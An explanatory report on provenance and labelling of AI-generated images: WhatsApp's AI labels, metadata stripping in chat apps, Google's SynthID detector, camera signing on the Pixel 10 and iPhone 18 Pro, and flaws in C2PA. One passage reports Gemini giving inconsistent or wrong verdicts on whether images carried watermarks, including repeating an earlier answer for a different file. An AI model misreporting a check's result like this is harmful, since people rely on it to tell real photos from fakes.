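WhatsApp shows channel administrators in some countries a banner saying they must label AI content. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026), WhatsApp has not named the countries, and administrators elsewhere may not have the option to add the label. WhatsApp's definition covers "any images, videos or other media made or edited using AI tools", whichever company made the tool. WABetaInfo takes this to include minor refinements.

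Under that reading, an administrator who uses AI to sharpen a photograph of a real protest must give it the same tag as a picture of a protest that never happened. Photographers objected to this on Instagram in 2024, and Instagram's current rules exempt small edits such as background blur. Meta therefore seems to treat the same retouched picture more strictly on WhatsApp than on Instagram, and nobody can remove the WhatsApp label.

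The larger weakness is that the label mostly depends on the administrator's honesty. A local newspaper's channel will probably comply, but a channel that exists to spread fabricated footage has good reason not to. Google's panel relies on a signed manifest that is hard to forge, but it shows the result where hardly anyone will look. WhatsApp could read the manifest when an administrator posts a file and show the result where the tag appears.

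The label does not cover private chats or groups. It is unclear whether the label stays on an update that a follower forwards to a group, where many people will first see it.

### What chat apps do with metadata

Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), written for people who document human rights abuses, found that a picture in an ordinary WhatsApp chat loses most of its metadata when sent from the phone's gallery but keeps it when sent through the "Document" option. A wider comparison, *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020), found that WhatsApp, Telegram, Viber and WeChat each kept only a few of an image's original metadata fields, mainly general descriptions and fixed camera settings.

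Those tests are six years old and did not cover manifests, which hardly any photograph had in 2020. More recent evidence is thinner but consistent with them. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a software company's blog post, lists WhatsApp among the services that remove C2PA manifests. According to developer documentation from Succinct, a cryptography company, services for sharing pictures mostly strip the metadata, while services that host files may keep it. Telegram's photo mode compresses the image and removes the metadata, while its file mode sends the original.

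Signal also removes metadata from photos to protect privacy. The best available evidence on Apple's Messages is indirect. Tom's Guide's *Google Messages is about to fix one of its biggest issues*, from around 2024, reported that Apple's app kept the resolution of pictures sent over RCS, the standard that is replacing SMS, but still compressed them. A signed photo would no longer match its manifest after compression unless Apple's software signed the compressed copy. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it does.

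These apps compress pictures because every member of a group has to download a copy, and compression removes the provenance manifest as a side effect. In a hypothetical but realistic example, a 4-megabyte photo sent to 200 people takes 800 megabytes of downloads, while a 200-kilobyte copy takes 40 megabytes.

A second reason is privacy. Phones often record the coordinates where a photo was taken, so a picture of a child in the garden can reveal the family's address to a large group. Removing this information by default protects people who do not know it is there. Many people who choose document mode for a sharper picture probably do not realize that they are also sending their location.

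If an app deletes a photo's coordinates but leaves the manifest alone, the two no longer match, because the manifest's hash also covers the block that holds the location. Google Photos would then show an error for a file modified without a proper update to its record, which a recipient could easily mistake for evidence of tampering. Keeping an invalidated manifest may therefore harm an honest photographer more than removing it.

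The better remedy is for the sender's app to check the original, make a smaller copy without the location, and sign a new manifest that records what it did. C2PA's format already allows this, and Google Photos does something similar on the phone. When a user edits a signed picture, Google Photos adds the edit to the record and signs it, although Google cautions that this does not always happen offline. A messaging company would need to issue signing certificates to its app and keep the keys from people running modified versions of it. It would also have to decide how much of the original record to pass on, because a camera's signature can reveal something about the sender.

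Succinct's software for camera apps can limit that disclosure by replacing the record with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that a photo passed the check without seeing the details behind it. The phone needs a network connection to generate the proof.

### Why the recipient's phone can check what the server cannot

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message with keys that only the phones in the conversation hold, so the company relaying the message cannot read it. WhatsApp has used this in private chats for years, as has Google Messages between Android phones. On 11 May 2026 Apple and Google began extending it to RCS conversations between iPhones and Android phones. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) lists the requirements as iOS 26.5 and a supported carrier for iPhone users, and the latest version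 of Google Messages for Android users. Weber (2026), in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*, adds that encryption is on by default and will gradually extend to existing conversations.

When an iPhone owner sends a picture to an Android phone in such a chat, the iPhone prepares and encrypts the file. Google and Apple then cannot read the manifest on a server, as TikTok does at upload. They also cannot strip the manifest or run a watermark detector or classifier on the picture in transit. If metadata is missing when the picture arrives, either the sender's phone removed it before encryption or the picture never had it.

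The Android phone then decrypts the message into an ordinary picture file, so encryption does not prevent the app from checking the file. To validate a manifest, the phone needs only the file and a current copy of the list of trusted signers, and does not have to send the picture anywhere.

Other checks are harder to move to the phone. A watermark detector would have to be part of the app, and an attacker who extracted it could test edits against it until it no longer found the watermark. A forensic classifier would use storage and battery power, and the company would have to update it for each new generator. Recovering a durable credential would require querying an outside repository, whose operator might learn that a particular phone had received a particular picture.

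Phones already examine private messages for other purposes. Google's suspicious message alerts work entirely on the phone, comparing incoming messages with ones that criminals have used to steal personal information. The text goes to Google only if the user taps "Report". A provenance check could also run on the phone and show its result only to the recipient. People who object to scanning in encrypted apps mostly fear that the software will report on the phone's owner, and a design that informs only the owner largely answers that objection. A later software change could send the result elsewhere, so users would have to trust the company or rely on outsiders being able to inspect the app.

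Encryption is therefore a poor reason to show nothing about a photo's provenance. Apple and Google both display a lock icon in encrypted RCS chats without requiring users to press and hold a message, and Google could mark verified camera photos with similar prominence. It is less clear whether the law will push the companies to do this. In California, that will depend partly on how the state defines a "mass messaging platform".

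### One signed photo sent by four routes

Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to every picture its camera takes. The table covers four ways to send a Pixel 10 photo of a flooded street to a friend with an Android phone. It combines separate findings about each app, since nobody seems to have published a test that sends one signed file by all four routes.

| Route | What arrives | What the friend sees in the chat | What the friend could find with some effort |
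|---|---|---|---|
| Google Messages, original quality | The original file with its manifest | The picture, with no notice on it | "Media captured with a camera", under Info |
| WhatsApp photo | A smaller copy, almost certainly without the manifest | The picture, with no notice | Nothing about its origin |
| WhatsApp document | The original file with its manifest and any location data | A file to open, with no preview and no notice | The camera reading, after saving the file and opening it in Google Photos |
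| Screenshot of the photo | A new file that shows the same scene | The picture, with no notice | Nothing about the original file |

The Google Messages result depends on a setting. Google's instructions for sending media offer "Optimized for chat", which is faster and uses less data, and "Original quality", which sends the picture at full resolution. Android Authority confirmed in 2024, when the second option was new, that it sent an uncompressed file, so the manifest should arrive intact. The smaller version would need a new signature from the sender's app to pass the check, and Google's instructions do not mention one. The app remembers the choice for later messages, so if the photographer once chose "Optimized for chat" to save mobile data, a friend who later receives the flood picture might be unable to see where it came from.

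If the friend had an iPhone, they would not have the panel under Info. They could still save the picture and open it in Google Photos, whose iPhone version shows credentials, but this would work only if Apple's app had received and saved the file unchanged.

Most people would send the picture as a WhatsApp photo without thinking about it, and this route leaves an honest sender worst off. C2PA's public checking tool would report no credentials, as it would for an unsigned fake. A friend who doubted the picture could ask the sender for the original or forward it to a fact-checkers' tipline. A durable credential might help, but only if the photographer's camera added the watermark and the friend had a tool that looks up the stored manifest, which Google Photos does not do.

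Sending the photo as a document preserves the evidence but is less convenient. iGeeksBlog's *How to send photos as documents in WhatsApp on iPhone* notes that the chat shows no preview, so the friend has to tap the file to see the picture. WhatsApp then displays the image without its provenance record, even though the app on the friend's phone has everything it would need to validate the manifest. Investigators who ask a witness for an original have good reason to insist on this method, but families seem unlikely to use it for holiday pictures. The photographer also has to be willing to share the exact location of the flood.

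A screenshot records only what was on the screen, so the new file does not include the camera's signature. Google may be planning to label such files, because one of the June drafts for Messages read "Parts of this screenshot or recording may include AI content". The label would help only if the phone that took the screenshot signed it and recorded what was on the screen. Anyone who wanted to hide a picture's history could use a phone that doesn't do this.

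If the flood picture is a fake from one of Google's own generators, the WhatsApp photo and the screenshot would still lose the manifest, but the SynthID watermark in the pixels would probably survive. The friend could save the picture and upload it to Gemini, which checks for both the watermark and Content Credentials, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. After an ordinary WhatsApp message, the friend therefore has a fair chance of confirming that a Google-made fake is synthetic, but almost no chance of confirming that a real photograph came from a camera.

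## Google's SynthID watermark check in Search and Chrome

Google has spent three years making its watermark check more accessible to ordinary users, and someone who doubts a picture from a chat can now upload it to Gemini to check it. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, introduced the SynthID watermark in 2023. In May 2024, SynthID was still a beta product for businesses that generated images through Google's cloud service, and viewers had no way to check an image for the watermark.

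### From a hidden panel to a question

In July 2024, Google brought the check to Lens, its picture search, and to Circle to Search, which lets Android users search for anything on the screen by drawing around it (*New ways to access About this image*). The result appeared in a panel called "About this image". To reach it through Lens, a person took a screenshot or downloaded the picture, opened the Google app, tapped the Lens icon and swiped up (PetaPixel, *Google's Circle to Search Can Now (Sometimes) Sniff Out Fake Photos*, 2024). Google's search tools therefore had a watermark check almost two years before the company promoted one there, but few people would have guessed that the panel could show a watermark result.

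In May 2025, Google built a separate website, the SynthID Detector. Users uploaded a file, and the site could highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark. According to Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated* (2025), journalists, researchers and developers had to join a waitlist.

The check became usable by the general public on 20 November 2025, when Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that anyone could upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI had made or edited it. Video followed in December and audio later. Users must sign in and can submit one file at a time. Google's help page gives a limit of about ten image checks in any 24 hours, which is too few for a busy newsroom.

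On 19 May 2026 Google extended the check to Search and promised the same for its Chrome browser within weeks. A person using Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode (the conversational version of Google Search) can now ask "Is this made with AI?" about a picture. Gemini answers the same question in Chrome. Circle to Search probably takes the fewest steps, because it works on top of other apps and the user doesn't have to save the picture first.

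Google also began reading Content Credentials in the Gemini app that day and planned to do so in Search and Chrome in the following months. Cameras can attach these credentials, so the check can help show that a photograph is authentic as well as expose a fake.

The separate website opened to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. The site accepts 20 file formats, sets a daily limit and bans bulk checks by software (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

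### What the answer means

Gemini can report that it found a SynthID watermark, that it did not find one, or that the result is unclear, perhaps because the picture has too little detail to carry a mark. The website gives only two results, "Watermark detected" and "Watermark not detected".

A positive result doesn't show whether a picture is wholly synthetic or retouched, the same problem that made Meta abandon its "Made with AI" label in 2024. Google's sample result reads "was made or edited with Google AI", and Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, notes that it also includes a warning that the file may have changed since. For video and audio, the website shows which segments carry a watermark, but for an image it reports only whether there is one.

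Very small edits may get no watermark. When Google began marking pictures changed with Reimagine, an AI feature in its photo editor, it gave the example of recolouring a small flower in the background (Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025)). Removing one person from the back of a crowd might also change few pixels.

Google's descriptions of what a negative result means conflict. The Gemini help page states that a missing watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the file. That is too strong, because the same page concedes that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. On its website, Google is more careful and warns that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. OpenAI is more cautious still. Its own detector draws no definite conclusion when it finds nothing, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer,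 more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

Rijo found no accuracy figures in the website's documentation. The nearest available figure comes from Google's own tests, in which Gowal and colleagues evaluated a version of SynthID meant for outside partners under conditions that Google chose. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.72% of marked images even under the worst alterations in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next best system.

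The chatbot has been less reliable than the watermark. In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture in which the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong appeared to cry during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters asked Gemini about it three times. Gemini first reported SynthID markers in the image. After the story was published, it called the image "an authentic photograph" and did not mention SynthID. The third time, it said SynthID showed the image was not made with Google AI. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored. Google never explained the discrepancy, and outsiders had no independent way to test for the mark.

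Six months later, the fact-checker Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, reported a more consistent fault. He uploaded a real picture and an AI picture to the same chat, one after the other, and asked about each. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file every time, whichever came first and whether the files were images or videos. Gemini could therefore have told a user that a real photograph was fake if the user had checked a fake one just before it. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and his own tests supported this.

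Schenk suspected the trouble came from putting a detector inside a chatbot. A language model has to call the detector, give it the right file, and describe the result correctly, and it can fail at any of these steps even when the detector works. The website avoids most of that risk because it shows one of two fixed results.

### One check for every 2,000 marked items

Google's announcement of 19 May 2026, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, reports that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, and that people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos.

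The comparison slightly understates use of the check, since Google had been marking files since 2023 and Gemini had offered the check for only six months. Google had marked more than 20 billion files when the check arrived. It marked roughly 80 billion more in the next 180 days, or 1,600 for each check run.

By 7 October the total was more than 180 billion, and Google counted over a million checks a day across Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. That was about one check for every 570 newly marked items, since the total had grown by 80 billion in 141 days, or about 570 million a day. Daily checks had also more than tripled from the Gemini app's early average of about 280,000. Letting people check in Search and Chrome seems to have contributed to this growth, but Gemini was also gaining users in this period and Google's figures don't separate the two effects.

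These ratios don't measure the share of marked pictures that somebody checked. People also check genuine photographs and other companies' images, so many of the 50 million checks were of files that Google had never marked. Most marked images probably never reach an audience, because people generate several versions and discard most of them. The first fact makes the ratios overstate how often people check the marked images that reach an audience, and the second makes them understate it. Nobody outside Google can tell which effect is larger. It would be more useful to know how many different people make a check in a month and how often they find a mark.

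Google's statistics count a check once, but thousands of readers may learn its result from a fact-checking article. The American fact-checking site Snopes says in its newsletter *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more* that SynthID now features in practically all of its stories debunking fake images, although it does not recommend relying on SynthID alone.

### Why a detector reads only its own watermark

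SynthID's decoder detects the pattern that SynthID's encoder adds, and it cannot distinguish another company's pattern from ordinary variation in the pixels. Google cannot simply build a detector for Meta's watermark, because most companies keep their systems secret. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concluded early on that developers would have to coordinate to make it possible to identify all watermarks efficiently.

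Other companies have since adopted SynthID. Nvidia uses it on video from its Cosmos models. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to its images, and extended it to audio in July. In its own May announcement, Google also named Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices.

Google and OpenAI use the same watermarking technology, but this did not immediately give users one place to check an image. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports a small test in July in which Gemini missed an image from ChatGPT and OpenAI's tool missed images from Gemini. The companies probably run separate versions of the watermark, each with its own detector. Users had to guess which company's generator had made a suspicious picture, which is often what they want to find out.

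The public website removes part of that guesswork by reading marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google has promised support for Apple soon. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) considered having to visit separate tools a major downside of the earlier arrangement.

The larger benefit is that a negative result becomes more informative as more generators add the mark. Suppose that half of the pictures people check are AI-generated. In the sample of GPT-Image-2 pictures described earlier, only 18% carried a SynthID mark. If that were the rate for all AI pictures, a negative result would lower the chance that a picture was AI-generated only from 50% to about 45%. If 90% carried a mark that the detector could read, a negative result would lower it to about 9%. The 50% and 90% are invented to illustrate why adding companies to one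 detector helps more than improving a detector that is already accurate on one company's files.

Coverage is still incomplete. ElevenLabs was on Google's list of adopters in May but is not among the four companies whose marks the website reads, so the website may find no mark in a cloned voice from its service. Shared marks also don't help with generators that people run on their own computers, where the user can often switch the marking off. Sharing a mark also carries a security risk, because a method that removed one version of SynthID might work on the others.

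The most convenient checks also have the narrowest coverage. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only watermarks from Google's own tools, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the checks in Search and Chrome in the same terms. Someone who circles a ChatGPT image on a phone could therefore get a negative answer, unless its Content Credentials are intact and the tool reads them. Someone who uploads the same image to the website would get a positive answer, a difference that the name "SynthID" does not suggest.

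### The other companies' detectors

EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's site for journalists who verify online material, published a guide to the main detectors in September 2026. The table combines its findings with the details above.

| Detector | Marks it reads | Files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector website | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
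| Gemini app | SynthID from Google; Content Credentials | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | SynthID and Content Credentials from OpenAI | Images, audio |
| Meta's identification page | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio, or a public web address |
| TikTok's detector (preview) | Content Credentials and watermarks from TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | Images, video |

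To rule out these companies' generators, a person would have to visit at least three of the sites, and would still learn nothing about generators whose makers offer no detector. OpenAI's page does not take video, so some journalists upload still frames from a clip and hope that the result holds for the rest. Reuters found in July that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, a common edit. Meta answered that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

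On 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union began to require AI companies to help the public detect their output. Later that month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS made the broadest assessment of the companies' detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and TikTok. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six detectors it found, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator.

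The review was done days after the duties began, before Google opened its website to the public. Its second finding is more worrying, because detecting your own watermark is the easiest version of the task. However, the reported failures were missed images, so a "detected" result from one of these tools is still strong evidence.

### Asking for a check or seeing a label

A check on request has advantages over a platform's label. It doesn't depend on the platform, so it works on a picture from a chat, a website or an old email if the watermark is still there. The person who asks will probably read the answer. A wrong answer misleads one person, while a wrong label misleads everyone who sees the post and may harm whoever posted it.

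The check runs only when someone asks for it, so it does nothing about the most successful fakes, which nobody thinks to question. The people most likely to ask already doubt the picture and perhaps need the answer least.

On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted a hoax picture of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support. He had gone into hospital on 14 June and had made few public appearances since, so many people found the picture believable, and it spread on X and Reddit. Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it the following day. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, used OpenAI's tool to confirm that the image came from OpenAI. The watermark, which OpenAI had announced only seven weeks earlier, had survived posting. But people who had already seen the picture learned it was fake only if they later came across a fact-check.

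A label on the post would have reached them when they needed it. Based on Meta's figures, Instagram showed its "AI info" label about 34 billion times a day in October 2024, while people now make about one million checks a day with Google's tools. Most of those label views probably made no impression, but even one in a thousand would be 34 million a day.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found in March that labels meant to appear automatically often don't. Automatic labelling also makes far more mistakes in total, because the software examines everything. A platform therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a website where people upload a few doubtful files, and will miss more fakes as a result.

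Google could narrow the gap in its own products. Search already holds copies of the pictures in its results, so it could check each one once, store the answer and show it beside the picture without learning anything new about the user. This would be harder in Chrome, because a browser that checked every image automatically would have to either send Google a record of what people look at or carry the detector on each computer, where attackers could reverse-engineer it. It is therefore reasonable for Chrome to check only when the user asks, but much less so for Search.

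Other platforms no longer need to build their own detectors. In May Google began offering selected partners an automated service that detects content from its own and other popular models, and it listed labelling synthetic media as one use. OpenAI opened its check to developers on 31 July, about three weeks after the McConnell picture appeared. A platform using either service can check a file for the mark when it arrives, before anyone sees the post.

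## Photos signed by the Pixel 10 and the iPhone 18 Pro

A watermark detector can identify the output of generators that add the watermark, but a genuine photograph has none. Someone who wants strangers to believe a real photo needs evidence from the camera. Google's Pixel 10 began to supply that evidence in September 2025, and Apple's iPhone 18 Pro followed a year later. The Pixel signs every photo automatically, while the iPhone signs only the photos its owner plans to authenticate but protects them better.

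### How the Pixel 10 signs a photo

Google's main problem was stopping anyone else from signing photos as the Pixel camera. Its solution, described in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), is to generate a pair of keys inside the phone's security chip, the Titan M2. The private key signs the photos and stays in the chip, from which it is very hard to extract.

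Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate vouching for the matching public key, it checks evidence that the phone sends about itself, a step called attestation. The evidence shows that the phone is a genuine device, that it started an approved version of Android, and that the request came from the real camera app. It also shows how recently the phone received security updates.

Google uses each key and certificate for only one photo. Otherwise, anyone could use a shared certificate to link a picture that a protester posted anonymously to one on the same person's public account. The certificate authority does not ask for a user account, and Google's policy forbids it to log information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a person.

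An offline phone cannot get the outside time-stamp that keeps a signature valid after its certificate expires. The Pixel makes its own time-stamps from a second clock, which the user cannot access, in a protected part of its processor. The clock synchronises when the phone is online and stays reliable offline as long as the phone is switched on.

The chip signs whatever picture the camera app gives it, after the phone's software has processed the image. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system. Someone who took control of the phone's software without failing attestation could, in principle, get a valid signature on a picture the camera never took.

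### How Apple makes a reference image

Apple (2026) announced a feature called Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 9 September. Apple (2026) explains in a technical paper published six days later why signing is difficult in a modern camera. Software has to turn the sensor's raw values into a viewable picture by reconstructing the full colour of each pixel, a step called demosaicing, and correcting for the lens. A signature on the raw values therefore covers data nobody can view as a picture, and a signature on the finished picture is only as trustworthy as all the software that processed it.

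Apple's answer is to sign the raw data on the phone and process it somewhere the phone's owner cannot interfere. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, summarises the whole design, which works in six steps:

1. The photographer turns the feature on in the phone's settings and selects Reference mode in the camera app. The main camera's sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware cannot change the pixel data.
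2. The sensor signs the data immediately after capture, before the operating system receives it.
3. The Secure Enclave, Apple's security chip, signs the few details that the sensor does not produce, such as focal length and the limits of the digital zoom.
4. The phone adds two time-stamps from Apple's servers and saves everything as a "digital negative", linked to the ordinary photo.
5. If the photographer later chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network also scores how closely the data match the output of a real sensor.
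6. The servers turn the data into a JPEG and sign it with Apple's own key.

The photo was taken between its two time-stamps. The phone requests a time-stamp token from Apple every 15 minutes on average, keeps the latest one, and requests another after the photo. If the two tokens arrived at 14:02 and 14:11, the photo must date from those nine minutes. A phone that was offline from Tuesday morning until Thursday evening would produce a window of two and a half days. If Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the start of the window, because the feature did not exist before then. Even a wide window can expose the common deception of presenting an old photo as a picture of today's news.

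The viewer sees a reference image beside the ordinary photo and compares the two. The reference image has no list of edits, so checking it doesn't depend on what each earlier program recorded, as validating a long editing history does. Sharing both images can put people in the picture at risk, because a witness's face that the photographer blurred in the ordinary photo is still visible in the reference image.

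Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, judges the feature the most reliable method yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. He has worked on trusted camera software with WITNESS for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. According to Gregory, each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. He supports Apple's decision to keep the scoring model secret because publishing it would help attackers. He notes that the technical paper does not specify whether the model checks for photos of a screen, a common way to pass off a fake as a new photo.

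Apple can later revoke a single reference image or every one from a particular sensor, a feature it built because "no security system is perfect" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). Outsiders cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, because both have the same Apple signature. Apple probably can, since it can revoke all the photos from one sensor. If an error by the scoring model led Apple to revoke a sensor's photos, an honest photographer would lose the proof of authenticity for every reference image taken with that sensor.

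Apple's criticism of C2PA's approach applies only partly to the Pixel. Apple objects that provenance metadata can tie an image to a public identity, which could endanger a photographer. This is a risk when a camera signs every photo with the same certificate, but Google largely prevents it by using each certificate only once. Apple also objects that signing at the end of processing requires trusting too much software, and this does apply to the Pixel.

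### Who can check each kind of photo

Google Photos shows the Pixel's record in a "How this was made" panel, like the one in Google Messages, on Android phones and iPhones but not on the web. According to Google, removing an object with Magic Eraser, an AI tool, adds "Edited with AI tools" to the label "Media captured with a camera", and cropping adds "Edited with non-AI tools".

The same heading can also appear on photos from phones that do not sign anything. Google Photos creates a provenance record for an unsigned picture when the user saves an AI edit, but not after an ordinary crop. The heading therefore usually appears on a picture from an older phone because AI changed something, whereas it appears on a Pixel 10 photo because a camera took the picture. Viewers have to read the lines beneath the heading to tell which case applies.

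Anyone with the Pixel's original file can also use C2PA's public checking tool or another company's validator, but according to Rechsteiner, viewing a reference image requires an iPhone, iPad or Mac running version 27 of Apple's software. Apple lets developers show reference images in their own apps on those systems, so a news organisation could build the comparison into its iPhone app, but its Android readers would not see it.

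9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate that a photo came* describes the notes in a test version of iOS 27 from August 2026. According to the notes, a recipient's Apple device could check a shared photo without telling Apple which photo it was, and the information sent would vary between sharing methods such as AirDrop and Messages. If the sender chose to include "All Photos Data", the transfer could contain unique hardware identifiers and parts of the scene the sender had cropped out. At launch, 9to5Mac reported that people could share reference images with the signatures attached.

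| | Pixel 10 photo | iPhone 18 Pro reference image |
|---|---|---|
| When the phone signs | Automatically, for every JPEG | Only in Reference mode |
| What the viewer's copy has | Google's signature on the finished photo | Apple's signature on the picture its servers developed |
| Where a viewer can check it | Google Photos on a phone, Google Messages on Android, or any compatible C2PA validator | Photos on Apple devices with version 27 software, or an app that uses Apple's interface |
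| After sharing | Survives in Google Photos and wherever an app passes on the file unchanged | Can travel with the photo to another Apple device, depending on the sharing method |
| In an Instagram feed | No camera label as of late summer 2026 | No camera label as of late summer 2026 |

For most viewers, the Instagram row matters most. All the Instagram labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded in late summer 2026 concern AI, so a signed photograph looked the same there as an unsigned one. Instagram apparently already checks C2PA manifests for signs of AI, and a Pixel photo's C2PA manifest includes a statement that a camera took it, so the main remaining step is for Instagram to decide to show that statement.

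### How few signed photos reach a website

IPTC runs a tool called Metawatch that downloads images from websites and checks their metadata. In mid-2026 it found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%, up from 0.09% in May), according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. The sites with manifests were mainly news publishers, in countries including Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Nepal and Japan, along with IPTC's own site. The source does not explain how IPTC chose the sites, so the figure is a rough indication for online news and not an estimate for the whole web.

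No camera maker appears among the signers. OpenAI signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two. A reader who found a credential on these sites was therefore more likely to be looking at an AI company's output than at a photograph signed by a camera. Some of the three Adobe images may have been taken with a camera that signs its photos, then edited and signed in an Adobe program.

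None of the 6,845 images had a camera maker's signature. If they were a random sample, this would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one image in 2,300 has one. The sample is not random, but the true share would have to be many times higher for an ordinary reader to notice.

The count does not separate photos that were never signed from photos that lost their signature on the way to the page, and both occur. In one of the 15 images, the file no longer matched the manifest's hash. IPTC attributes most such mismatches to the networks that compress and deliver web images. In another image, the signing certificate had expired.

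The supply of signed photos is growing slowly. Rechsteiner names Leica, Sony and Nikon as camera makers that use Content Credentials, alongside Google's Pixel 10. Apple's Reference Image works only with the main camera on two phones, which start at $1,199 and $1,299. At launch, Apple did not offer it in China, and people in the European Union could view and develop reference images but not take them. California's requirement for camera makers does not take effect until 2028.

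Hany Farid, an expert on deepfakes and computational photography, told Axios in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) that significant adoption of Apple's system would take time, because people need new hardware and have to choose to take a photo that includes the data. They also have to develop the negative afterwards. Apple cannot later authenticate a picture taken in the normal mode, so a bystander who photographs a police shooting would have to think of changing the camera mode first. A Pixel 10 would sign that picture automatically. Google's weaker signature is probably more useful for unplanned news photographs than a stronger one that hardly anyone will have, while Apple's suits photojournalists who expect their pictures to be challenged.

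### What a signature proves

A signature protects a record from later changes but does not make it true, so a misleading record can pass every check. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites earlier security analyses in which attackers replaced a file's manifest with one containing altered statements, or made new content match the record stored for other content.

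Adam Horshack demonstrated a way to make Nikon's Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. The forged file still had a signature from a genuine Nikon camera, so viewers were protected only if their tool checked whether the certificate had been revoked.

Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the Nikon signature as valid while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). C2PA had certified both tools as conforming products, but neither mentioned the revocation.

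The Nikon file was part of the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and work out what an attacker could do even when every participant follows the rules. A flaw found this way is in the design, so careful programming alone will not remove it. The researchers took two security goals from C2PA's specification and added three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

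| Goal | Set by C2PA? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the signed record | Yes | Tools can accept records signed with a key known to be compromised |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | Yes | The same weakness defeats this goal |
| Agree on when the signing took place | No | Someone can replace the time-stamp without detection |
| Give the same result in every conforming tool | No | Tools contradict one another about the same file |
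| Detect changes anywhere in the file | No | Some parts of the file have no protection |

The most serious problem is revocation. C2PA's specification makes the check for revoked certificates optional, to protect privacy. The only check C2PA permits requires the tool to ask the certificate's issuer, which then learns that someone is examining a file signed with that certificate. Because the Pixel uses each certificate only once, the request could reveal which photo the person is looking at.

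Golaszewski and colleagues propose that tools download a list of revoked certificates and search it privately, which C2PA forbids. This would protect readers better, but the list could become long if Google had to revoke a separate certificate for every photo from a compromised phone.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro also protects privacy by leaving a photo's location outside the hash, so the owner can delete it later without breaking the manifest. But when the researchers changed the location in a Pixel photo, a conforming tool displayed the false one without a warning. Apple's system does not use location as evidence. So neither phone can prove that a photo of a flood was taken in the town named in the caption, which is often the claim in dispute.

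Some signed files later fail validation even though nobody has changed them. In one reported case, an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later. United States law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. The Pixel's protected clock is meant to prevent such failures. Apple signs each reference image with two methods, one of which, ML-DSA-87, is designed to resist attack by future quantum computers.

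C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4, published in April, addresses none of their concerns. They also say the certification programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine how a product works. They studied an early version of the programme, so C2PA may have tightened it since.

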